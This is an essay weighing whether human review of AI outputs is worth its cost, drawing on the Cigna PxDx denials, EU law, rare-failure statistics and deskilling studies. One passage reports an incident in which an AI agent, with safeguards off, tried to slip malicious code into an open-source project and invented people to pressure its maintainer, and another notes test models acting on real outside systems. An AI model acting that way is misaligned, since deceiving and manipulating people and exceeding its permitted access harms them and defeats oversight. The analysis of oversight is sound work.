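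### Repairing review or dropping it

A cheaper fix is to have reviewers check fewer outputs, chosen so that a larger share contain errors. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Suppose an AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and the 5% of outputs it is least sure of contain 80% of its errors. The error rate among those outputs is 1.6%, and the required reward falls to about $156 even with no planted errors. Reviewers could skip the other 95%, but this again depends on the AI's confidence reflecting its accuracy. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, and using its confidence to decide which questions to send to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

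If the AI can't flag its likely errors, someone has to check everything carefully, and planted errors don't reduce that cost. At an error rate of 0.1%, careful checks of 1,000 outputs cost $2,000 and catch 0.9 real errors on average. That is about $2,200 per real error caught, not including the cost of planting errors.

The evidence on vigilance is therefore a strong objection to full review as it is usually done, where people read a stream of nearly perfect outputs with no planted errors and little to gain from finding a real one. Whether an organisation should repair this kind of review or drop it depends mostly on how much harm a missed error would do. If it keeps the review unchanged, it pays for every check while the share of errors it catches probably falls as its AI improves.

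## Does the human sign-off prevent harm or assign blame?

An organisation can have good reasons to keep a review that catches nothing. A signature may satisfy a law that requires a person to make the decision, or move the blame for errors onto whoever signed. A review kept for these reasons may still catch errors, but it can also last for years without preventing any harm.

Suppose the insurer's staff from the earlier example spend two seconds approving each draft and never change one. At $90 an hour, 1,000 approvals cost $50. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the five errors still cost $2,500, or $500 each. Suppose also that the insurer would bear the whole loss if it used the AI alone, but only $300 per error if it can pass off signed errors as isolated human mistakes. The signatures then save the insurer $1,000. Its customers bear that $1,000 instead, so the insurer and its customers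 together are worse off by the $50 spent on approvals.

### The person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the system. Elish notes that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

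One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public story left out the designers, managers and regulators who had put them in that position.

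She also discusses the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

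These people monitored machines, whereas a reviewer approves each output before it takes effect. The reviewer has more formal control, which makes them easier to blame. Their signature shows that they could have stopped the error, even if they had two seconds to decide and no access to the file.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that most evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that these policies therefore do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use and by shifting responsibility from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it.

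Green's clearest example of the second harm is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the vendors had decided that detectives would use the system.

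Green's example of the first harm is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, it must be good enough to justify those changes. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

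This argument applies less directly to reliable AI, because Green worries that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. Emanuel and colleagues are concerned instead with reviewers who make a good system worse. The evidence on oversight is also less one-sided than Green suggests, since hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores. But the point about responsibility holds for an accurate system too. The leaders who deploy it still choose where to use it and how much time reviewers get, and a reviewer's signature can hide those choices.

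### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-documented case of human sign-off with almost no review comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The software involved was much simpler than modern AI, so the case is better evidence about sign-off than about AI accuracy.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna handled this. A system called PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022,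 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one doctor denied 121,000 of them.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

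The sign-off had to be quick for denying small claims to save money. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, involving a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. At a few hundred dollars each, ordinary denials would have wiped out that saving. The duty to review had therefore protected patients from denials of small claims by making them expensive, and the quick signature removed that protection. Some of the tests were probably unnecessary, so whether patients were worse off overall depends on how many of the denials were wrong. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna has published that number.

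Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines, and accounts for denials of less than 1% of all claims. Patients have already had the treatment when the claim is reviewed, and most pay nothing extra after a denial. The doctor who ordered the test can appeal or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also said the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that savings go to its clients. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company said a physician individually reviews mismatched claims, at most 50 at a time.

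Most of this concerns how much harm the system could do. For instance, the 94% figure covers claims that no doctor needed to see, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors read the other 6%. Only the claim of individual review addresses the main charge, and that claim is hard to reconcile with 1.2 seconds per case.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), finding that they did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per claim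 could not even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, he had to take the patients' allegations as true, so he ruled on what the plans meant, not on what Cigna's doctors had done.

The patients also lost on several points. Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never processed their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients suing other insurers face the same difficulty, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

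The facts remain in dispute. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

### How the fear of blame changes decisions

Blame also affects what reviewers decide. A bail judge's mistaken release may make the news, while a mistaken detention stays hidden. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges would be blamed less for a visible mistake if the algorithm had recommended leniency. This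 is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a machine's mistake.

A reviewer who departs from the AI's recommendation loses protection from blame. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and about 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% did, which is not clearly different from the result without AI. The pattern was similar for a missed lung cancer. Participants were more forgiving if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

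The participants each reacted alone to a short description, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. But a radiologist can fear a jury's verdict without knowing what it would be. For the radiologist, the safest course is to accept every alarm the AI raises, including the false ones. That could partly explain why the radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study rejected fewer alarms over time, though nobody has tested this explanation there.

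Whether this pressure does harm depends on how accurate the AI is. If it stops reviewers from overruling an AI that is more accurate than they are, they make wrong overrides less often and patients may benefit. But it also discourages the correct overrides that justify having a reviewer. An organisation whose reviewers are too frightened to disagree gets the same results as the AI alone would give, but also pays for the reviewers.

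### What European law requires of a reviewer

The European Union has two main rules on human review, and neither requires a person to check everything an AI produces. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

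Sampled review could meet these duties in many settings. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay partly to a wish to have technical standards ready first. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act should take full effect in 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo,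 who criticises what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only bought time.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under the GDPR, a human reviewer therefore normally takes part in every significant decision, but under the exceptions may step in only on request. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clearer when organisations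 may automate decisions.

The word "solely" creates a loophole because an organisation could add a person who approves everything. European regulators have tried to close it by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Green notes that some guidance also treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often.

### What accountability is worth without accuracy

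Defenders of review can accept that a reviewer doesn't improve accuracy and still want one. Someone who loses their insurance or their liberty may want to know why, ask for another review, see somebody face consequences, and make sure that it doesn't happen to others. An AI system can't face consequences such as losing a medical licence. Under Parsons and Rodman's condition, the clinician must still reason about the decision, so a signature alone isn't enough. On this view, a slightly less accurate process may be preferable if someone can honestly answer for it.

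Accountability can also improve the review itself. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy. This supports making reviewers accountable, provided they have the means to do better, which a Cigna doctor who never saw the patient's file did not have.

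It is less clear that any of this requires a person to check every output. Somebody who investigates a complaint can spend an hour on one case, and will often explain the decision better than a reviewer who approved it among 50 others. But the investigator may find a respectable reason for a decision that the AI reached in some other way. Where people are owed the reasoning as well as the decision, as in criminal sentencing, a person probably does have to reason through each case.

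Appeals are a limited safeguard because they reach only the people who complain. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% (an invented figure) of its 300,000 denials were wrong and those patients appealed at the expected rate, appeals would have reached 1,500 of the 30,000 errors. Wrongly denied patients might appeal more often than others, but even at 20%, appeals would have missed 24,000 errors. A patient with a missed tumour doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Appeals work best when people can recognise the error, can afford to contest it and can still get a remedy.

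Sanctions do more good if they fall on someone who can change the system. An executive responsible for an AI system can test it, restrict it or replace it, while a reviewer can only reject one output at a time. In a somewhat similar arrangement, each bank in the United Kingdom names a senior manager for each area of the business, and regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Nobody expects the manager to approve every transaction. A named executive is also better placed to stop a failing system, because a sudden jump in denials shows up in the totals before any single reviewer would notice it.

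Insurance and developer liability can serve other purposes of accountability, namely compensating victims and reducing errors. Insurance pays victims without anyone having to explain what went wrong, although a rising premium can push an organisation to use a safer system. Making developers liable puts the cost on those best able to reduce the AI's error rate. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product, so victims need not prove that the developer was negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, but it wouldn't help someone whose insurer had wrongly refused to pay for a blood test. Victims must also show that AI was involved, which three of the Cigna patients could not do. Replacing review with liability therefore requires organisations to record which decisions AI made and tell the people affected.

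Together, these measures could provide most of what defenders want from accountability when errors are visible and reversible. They are a poor substitute when the harm is permanent or the victim can't detect it. For example, an appeal against a wrongful arrest can't undo the time someone spent in a cell. An organisation can address this without checking every output by requiring a person to approve denials, arrests and other adverse decisions, while letting favourable ones through automatically. Cigna's system was arranged this way, and might have been defensible if the doctors had read the files.

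### How to recognise an empty review

The easiest sign to check of whether people are really reviewing is how long they spend on each case. If the average is shorter than the time it takes to open the file, as it was at Cigna, they can't be reviewing it. Court staff in Los Angeles had four minutes for each default judgment, which is enough to read something. A long average proves less, because a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it.

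The reviewer also needs evidence beyond the AI's conclusion. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims routed for denial lacked basic facts such as the patient's gender. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, could look up the records themselves.

A reviewer's authority depends partly on their formal power, but mostly on what happens to them when they use it. A reviewer who is formally allowed to reject any output has little real authority if each rejection requires a written defence and each approval takes one click. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. An organisation that wants a real review should avoid rewarding speed alone and give reviewers a way to report recurring faults to someone who can fix them.

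A reviewer's override record is the easiest evidence of real checking to misread, though also the most tempting to use. Regulators are right to be suspicious of a reviewer who always agrees with a mediocre algorithm. But if an AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to change in a batch of 1,000. A minimum override rate would then push reviewers to spoil correct outputs to look independent. Deliberately planting errors is a fairer test, because a careful reviewer will overrule most of them, while a rubber-stamper will approve them all.

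## Does review protect against rare and severe failures?

Probably the best argument for full review is that it can prevent enough rare, severe failures to be worth its cost, even when an AI is nearly always right. Whether it does depends on how often such failures happen and how often a reviewer would catch one, and organisations seldom know either.

### What a clean record can't rule out

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples carefully audits 10,000 of its AI's drafts and finds no severe failures. If the AI failed severely in 3 of every 10,000 drafts, the chance of finding none would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000, but it can't rule out a rate just under that, which would mean nearly 300 severe failures a year if it handles a million claims.

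The earlier figure of 180 clean drafts comes from the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the insurer would need 300,000 clean drafts. An AI with exactly that failure rate would have a 90% chance of producing 10,000 drafts without a severe failure.

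A perfect AI would also produce 10,000 clean drafts, so the limit is not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in decisions out of caution can backfire, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several of these limits compounds the pessimism.

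Developers can learn more from a small test by running each question many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test contains hundreds or thousands of questions, while AI models in use answer billions a day. A model that answers a question dangerously once in 1,000 attempts will usually pass a test that asks it once. The researchers estimated the chance of a bad answer to each question, measured how quickly that chance rose among the riskiest questions, and extended the trend to a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a danger but too imprecise to determine whether a $3 check is worth paying for.

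### When the past record misleads

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If the insurer introduces a new claim form or starts covering a new treatment, its 10,000 clean drafts are weak evidence about what the AI will do next.

An update to the AI also makes the old record less relevant, even if average accuracy improves. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, note that an improved model can work less well with its reviewers if its remaining errors fall on cases that people also get wrong. They recommend that hospitals repeat their audits after every material version change.

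Deliberate attacks are worse, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. For example, an odd phrase might make the AI approve a false claim but appear in only one honest claim in 100,000. A fraudster who discovers the phrase can put it in every claim, and the failure rate then depends on how many claims the fraudster sends.

One AI can also repeat the same mistake everywhere. If each of 1,000 claims handlers has an independent 1% chance of misreading a policy clause, about ten will misread it. If all 1,000 rely on one AI with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent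 judges would.

Asking several copies of the AI helps little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies also tend to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this overlap may occur because some questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected.

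Mistakes that the AI repeats often are the easiest to find without full review. If a mistake spoils 1% of drafts, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled draft. Full review is better when the mistake arises only in rare conditions, or when even the first few failures would be unacceptable.

### Adding the rare failure to the calculation

If a severe failure has probability q per output and causes a loss of M, and a reviewer catches it with probability k, the cost formula gains the term q·k·M.

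When the insurer's AI was wrong 0.5% of the time, review lost $3.49 per draft. Suppose that one draft in 100,000 also contains an error that costs $5 million, such as a $500 payment with four extra zeros, or a refusal of urgent treatment that leads to a patient's death and a lawsuit. If reviewers catch 30% of these errors, review saves another $15 per draft on average, for a net gain of $11.51. If they catch only 3%, it saves another $1.50 and still loses $1.99. Review breaks even if they catch about 7%.

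This benefit can't be measured directly, but it is also hard to rule out. With a catch rate of 30%, review breaks even if about one draft in 430,000 fails severely. The insurer would need about 1.3 million clean drafts to be confident that the true rate was lower, and it will probably have to decide long before it has that many. But anyone can justify any amount of review by imagining a large enough disaster, so a defender of review should at least say what the failure would be and why a reviewer would notice it.

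Reviewers can also cause disasters. If a reviewer turned a correct draft into a $5 million mistake once in a million drafts, that would cost $5 per draft on average and cancel a third of the $15.

A catch rate of 30% may also be optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, and a reviewer who checks 200 drafts a day would see a 1-in-100,000 failure only about once in 500 working days. The insurer would need about a million drafts to see ten such failures, so it can't estimate k from its own history and would have to rely on planted errors.

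### Can the reviewer see the failure?

One of the insurer's two disasters would be much easier for a reviewer to spot than the other. A $5 million payment on a $500 claim is obviously wrong, but a refusal based on an incomplete medical file may read well, and the reviewer would have to open the file and notice what was missing.

People can be good at catching errors that are visible in the text. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers added common types of errors, such as confusing left and right, to a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. However, errors were far more frequent in this test than 1 in 100,000.

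Omissions are harder to spot. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits left out clinically relevant information. The errors in the summaries had little potential for harm on average, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But a doctor who reads only the summary can't catch a harmful omission.

Reviewers may not notice that an AI has stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

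In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians still got more than half the cases right, so they caught many individual errors. But most of them failed to report that the system had broken, the step that would protect the next patient. An organisation could detect so large a change by regularly running the AI on cases with known answers, without relying on anyone's impression. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most real systems do.

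### Does the reviewer make the same mistakes as the AI?

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time may catch fewer than 90% of an AI's errors, because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of a hospital that compares its doctors and its AI on 1,000 cases. Only the doctors are wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the AI is wrong in 6.0%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%. The doctors are right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

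Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in software in 1986. They ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In medicine, Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

Even so, people's errors usually overlap less with an AI's than another AI's errors would. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic legal evidence. The correlation in success and failure was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. The advantage varies by task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors were strongly correlated in one data set and more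 modestly in another.

Full review can weaken this independence, because reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Each question was decided by the most common answer among three people. Where the AI model Sonnet was wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without AI help and 20.6% of the time when they saw a shortlist of Sonnet's likeliest answers, with a short reason for each. For unsafe plans described in detail, the share that people identified correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

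The comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. The participants were recruited through an online platform, and the AI was right only 65.3% of the time, so the figures don't transfer directly to experts checking a reliable AI. But they are a reason not to use a reviewer's unaided accuracy as the catch rate. If the insurer's reviewers could identify 10% of severe failures unaided, and seeing the AI's draft reduced that by the same proportion, they would catch 5.6%, which is below break-even.

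Having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, as Amoei and colleagues recommend, didn't work in the heart-sound study. When the AI was always wrong, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study was small, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that it restores independence. Answering first would also turn the insurer's two-minute check into a full assessment of every claim.

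### A ship and a software project

In two incidents from 2026, people stopped serious AI errors, though in one case only after another person had let the error through. In the spring, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

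According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence connected to a Chinese ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. One source said the report "almost started a war". Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

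The analyst passed on the chatbot's error, though it isn't known how carefully the analyst had checked the answer. The officials caught the error because they went back to the evidence before the boarding happened. This case supports careful review before such drastic actions, but not necessarily of everything a chatbot writes.

The other incident began as a test of AI agents' hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried in July to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions of such models have.

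This is a good example of what review can do. The maintainer could read the malicious code, didn't depend on the agent for an opinion of it, and had to approve it before anything would happen. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The attack also targeted the reviewer, so if the maintainer had been less suspicious, the review process might have become part of the attack.

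Such stories can't show what share of errors reviewers catch. A reviewer who quietly corrects a dangerous error seldom makes the news, and if everyone misses an error, people may never connect the harm to an AI.

### Limiting the damage instead

Some alternatives to review don't depend on anyone noticing an error. If the insurer's software blocks every automatic payment above $10,000, a draft with extra zeros can cost at most $10,000 instead of $5 million. At one such error in 100,000 drafts, the expected loss falls from $50 per draft to at most 10 cents, so a two-minute check for this kind of error is no longer worth $3. A person can review the payments that should exceed the limit. If these make up one draft in 1,000, spending an hour on each costs an average of 9 cents per draft.

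A limit on an AI's actions works even if no one predicts how the AI will go wrong, as long as someone can say what it must never do. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models under test had acted on real outside systems, and said it believed that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented this. After its own incident, AISI began adding tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. But a payment limit doesn't help a patient whose urgent treatment the AI refuses, so a person would still need to review refusals.

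Making actions reversible reduces the loss from an error, and delaying them gives someone time to find the error. An insurer that holds unusual payments for two days can cancel one if the customer or the bank questions it. A delay doesn't help if nobody checks the action, and it can seriously harm a patient who needs treatment that night. Boarding a ship can't be undone, so the officials' only chance was to stop the operation beforehand.

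Automatic tests are cheapest for errors visible in the output, which are also the errors that review catches best. In the radiology test, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the planted errors for 3 cents per report, compared with 42 cents for the fastest human reader. But a second AI may share the first one's blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using a model from another company only partly solves this. An AI reviewer also needs an independent specification of what the software should do, because otherwise it can only check the code against itself. Even a machine-checked proof can't show that the specification itself is wrong.

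This leaves review to catch the failures for which nobody has written a test or a limit. Review is hardest to replace when such a failure would be irreversible and a reviewer has the evidence and the time to stop it. These conditions hold more often for particular actions than for every output of a system, so an organisation can often cover these cases by reviewing a small share of outputs very carefully.

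An organisation can also combine review with other protections, but the benefit depends on whether they fail on the same cases. If a reviewer and an automatic test each miss 10% of severe failures independently, both will miss only 1%. If both miss the same unusual cases, they could together miss nearly 10%, and the organisation would be paying for a second protection that adds little.

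## Does reviewing AI output keep human skill alive?

Review might be worth doing even if it catches few errors, because it could keep people able to do the work themselves. A hospital needs doctors who can diagnose without AI in case the system fails or its supplier withdraws it. While the system is in use, the hospital also needs people who can recognise bad output. Defenders of review say that a doctor who reviews every case stays in practice. There is some evidence that people who rely on AI lose skill or never acquire it, but very little that reviewing its output prevents this.

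### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which describes industrial plants where operators had gone from controlling the process by hand to monitoring an automatic system and taking over when it failed. After a long period of monitoring, an operator who had once steadied the process with a few smooth adjustments might overshoot and make it swing back and forth. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so mainly when something is wrong.

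Mental skills fade too. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operators of her day had learned under manual control, and she warned that later generations would lack those skills. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

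This is a good argument for keeping people in practice, but a doubtful one for having them review AI output. The operators Bainbridge described were in the control room and responsible for the process, and she still expected them to lose their skill. Making them keep a log would not solve the problem, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Reviewing a diagnosis takes more thought than watching a dial, so it may preserve more skill, but her paper gives no reason to assume it preserves enough.

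### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In about the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In about the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

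A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from everything else that changed. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference. The increased workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates were high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

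The results with the AI switched on are also odd, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI arrived. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Either the AI only partly made up for lost skill, the later patients had fewer adenomas, or their doctors had less time to find them. It is also unclear how much patients were harmed, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

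*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and in 27.2% after losing it. That difference could easily be chance, although the data are also consistent with a true fall of about five percentage points.

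Both studies could be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on randomly chosen days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be strongest while doctors are using the AI and fade after they stop.

The Polish doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas, since they had 27.6 years of experience on average and did 47% of their later examinations without AI. They may instead have got used to having the AI point things out, and searched less thoroughly on days when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. Such a habit might be easy to reverse, but it would still harm the first patients examined after an AI failed.

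If AI did cause the fall, the study is evidence against the idea that staying involved protects skill. The Polish doctors held the camera, searched the bowel themselves and decided what to remove, which is much more active than approving a finished report.

### Two trials of learning and practice

Two sets of randomised experiments from 2026 avoid the problems of a before-and-after comparison, but they tested something different. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. That half didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, a gap the paper reports as 17%.

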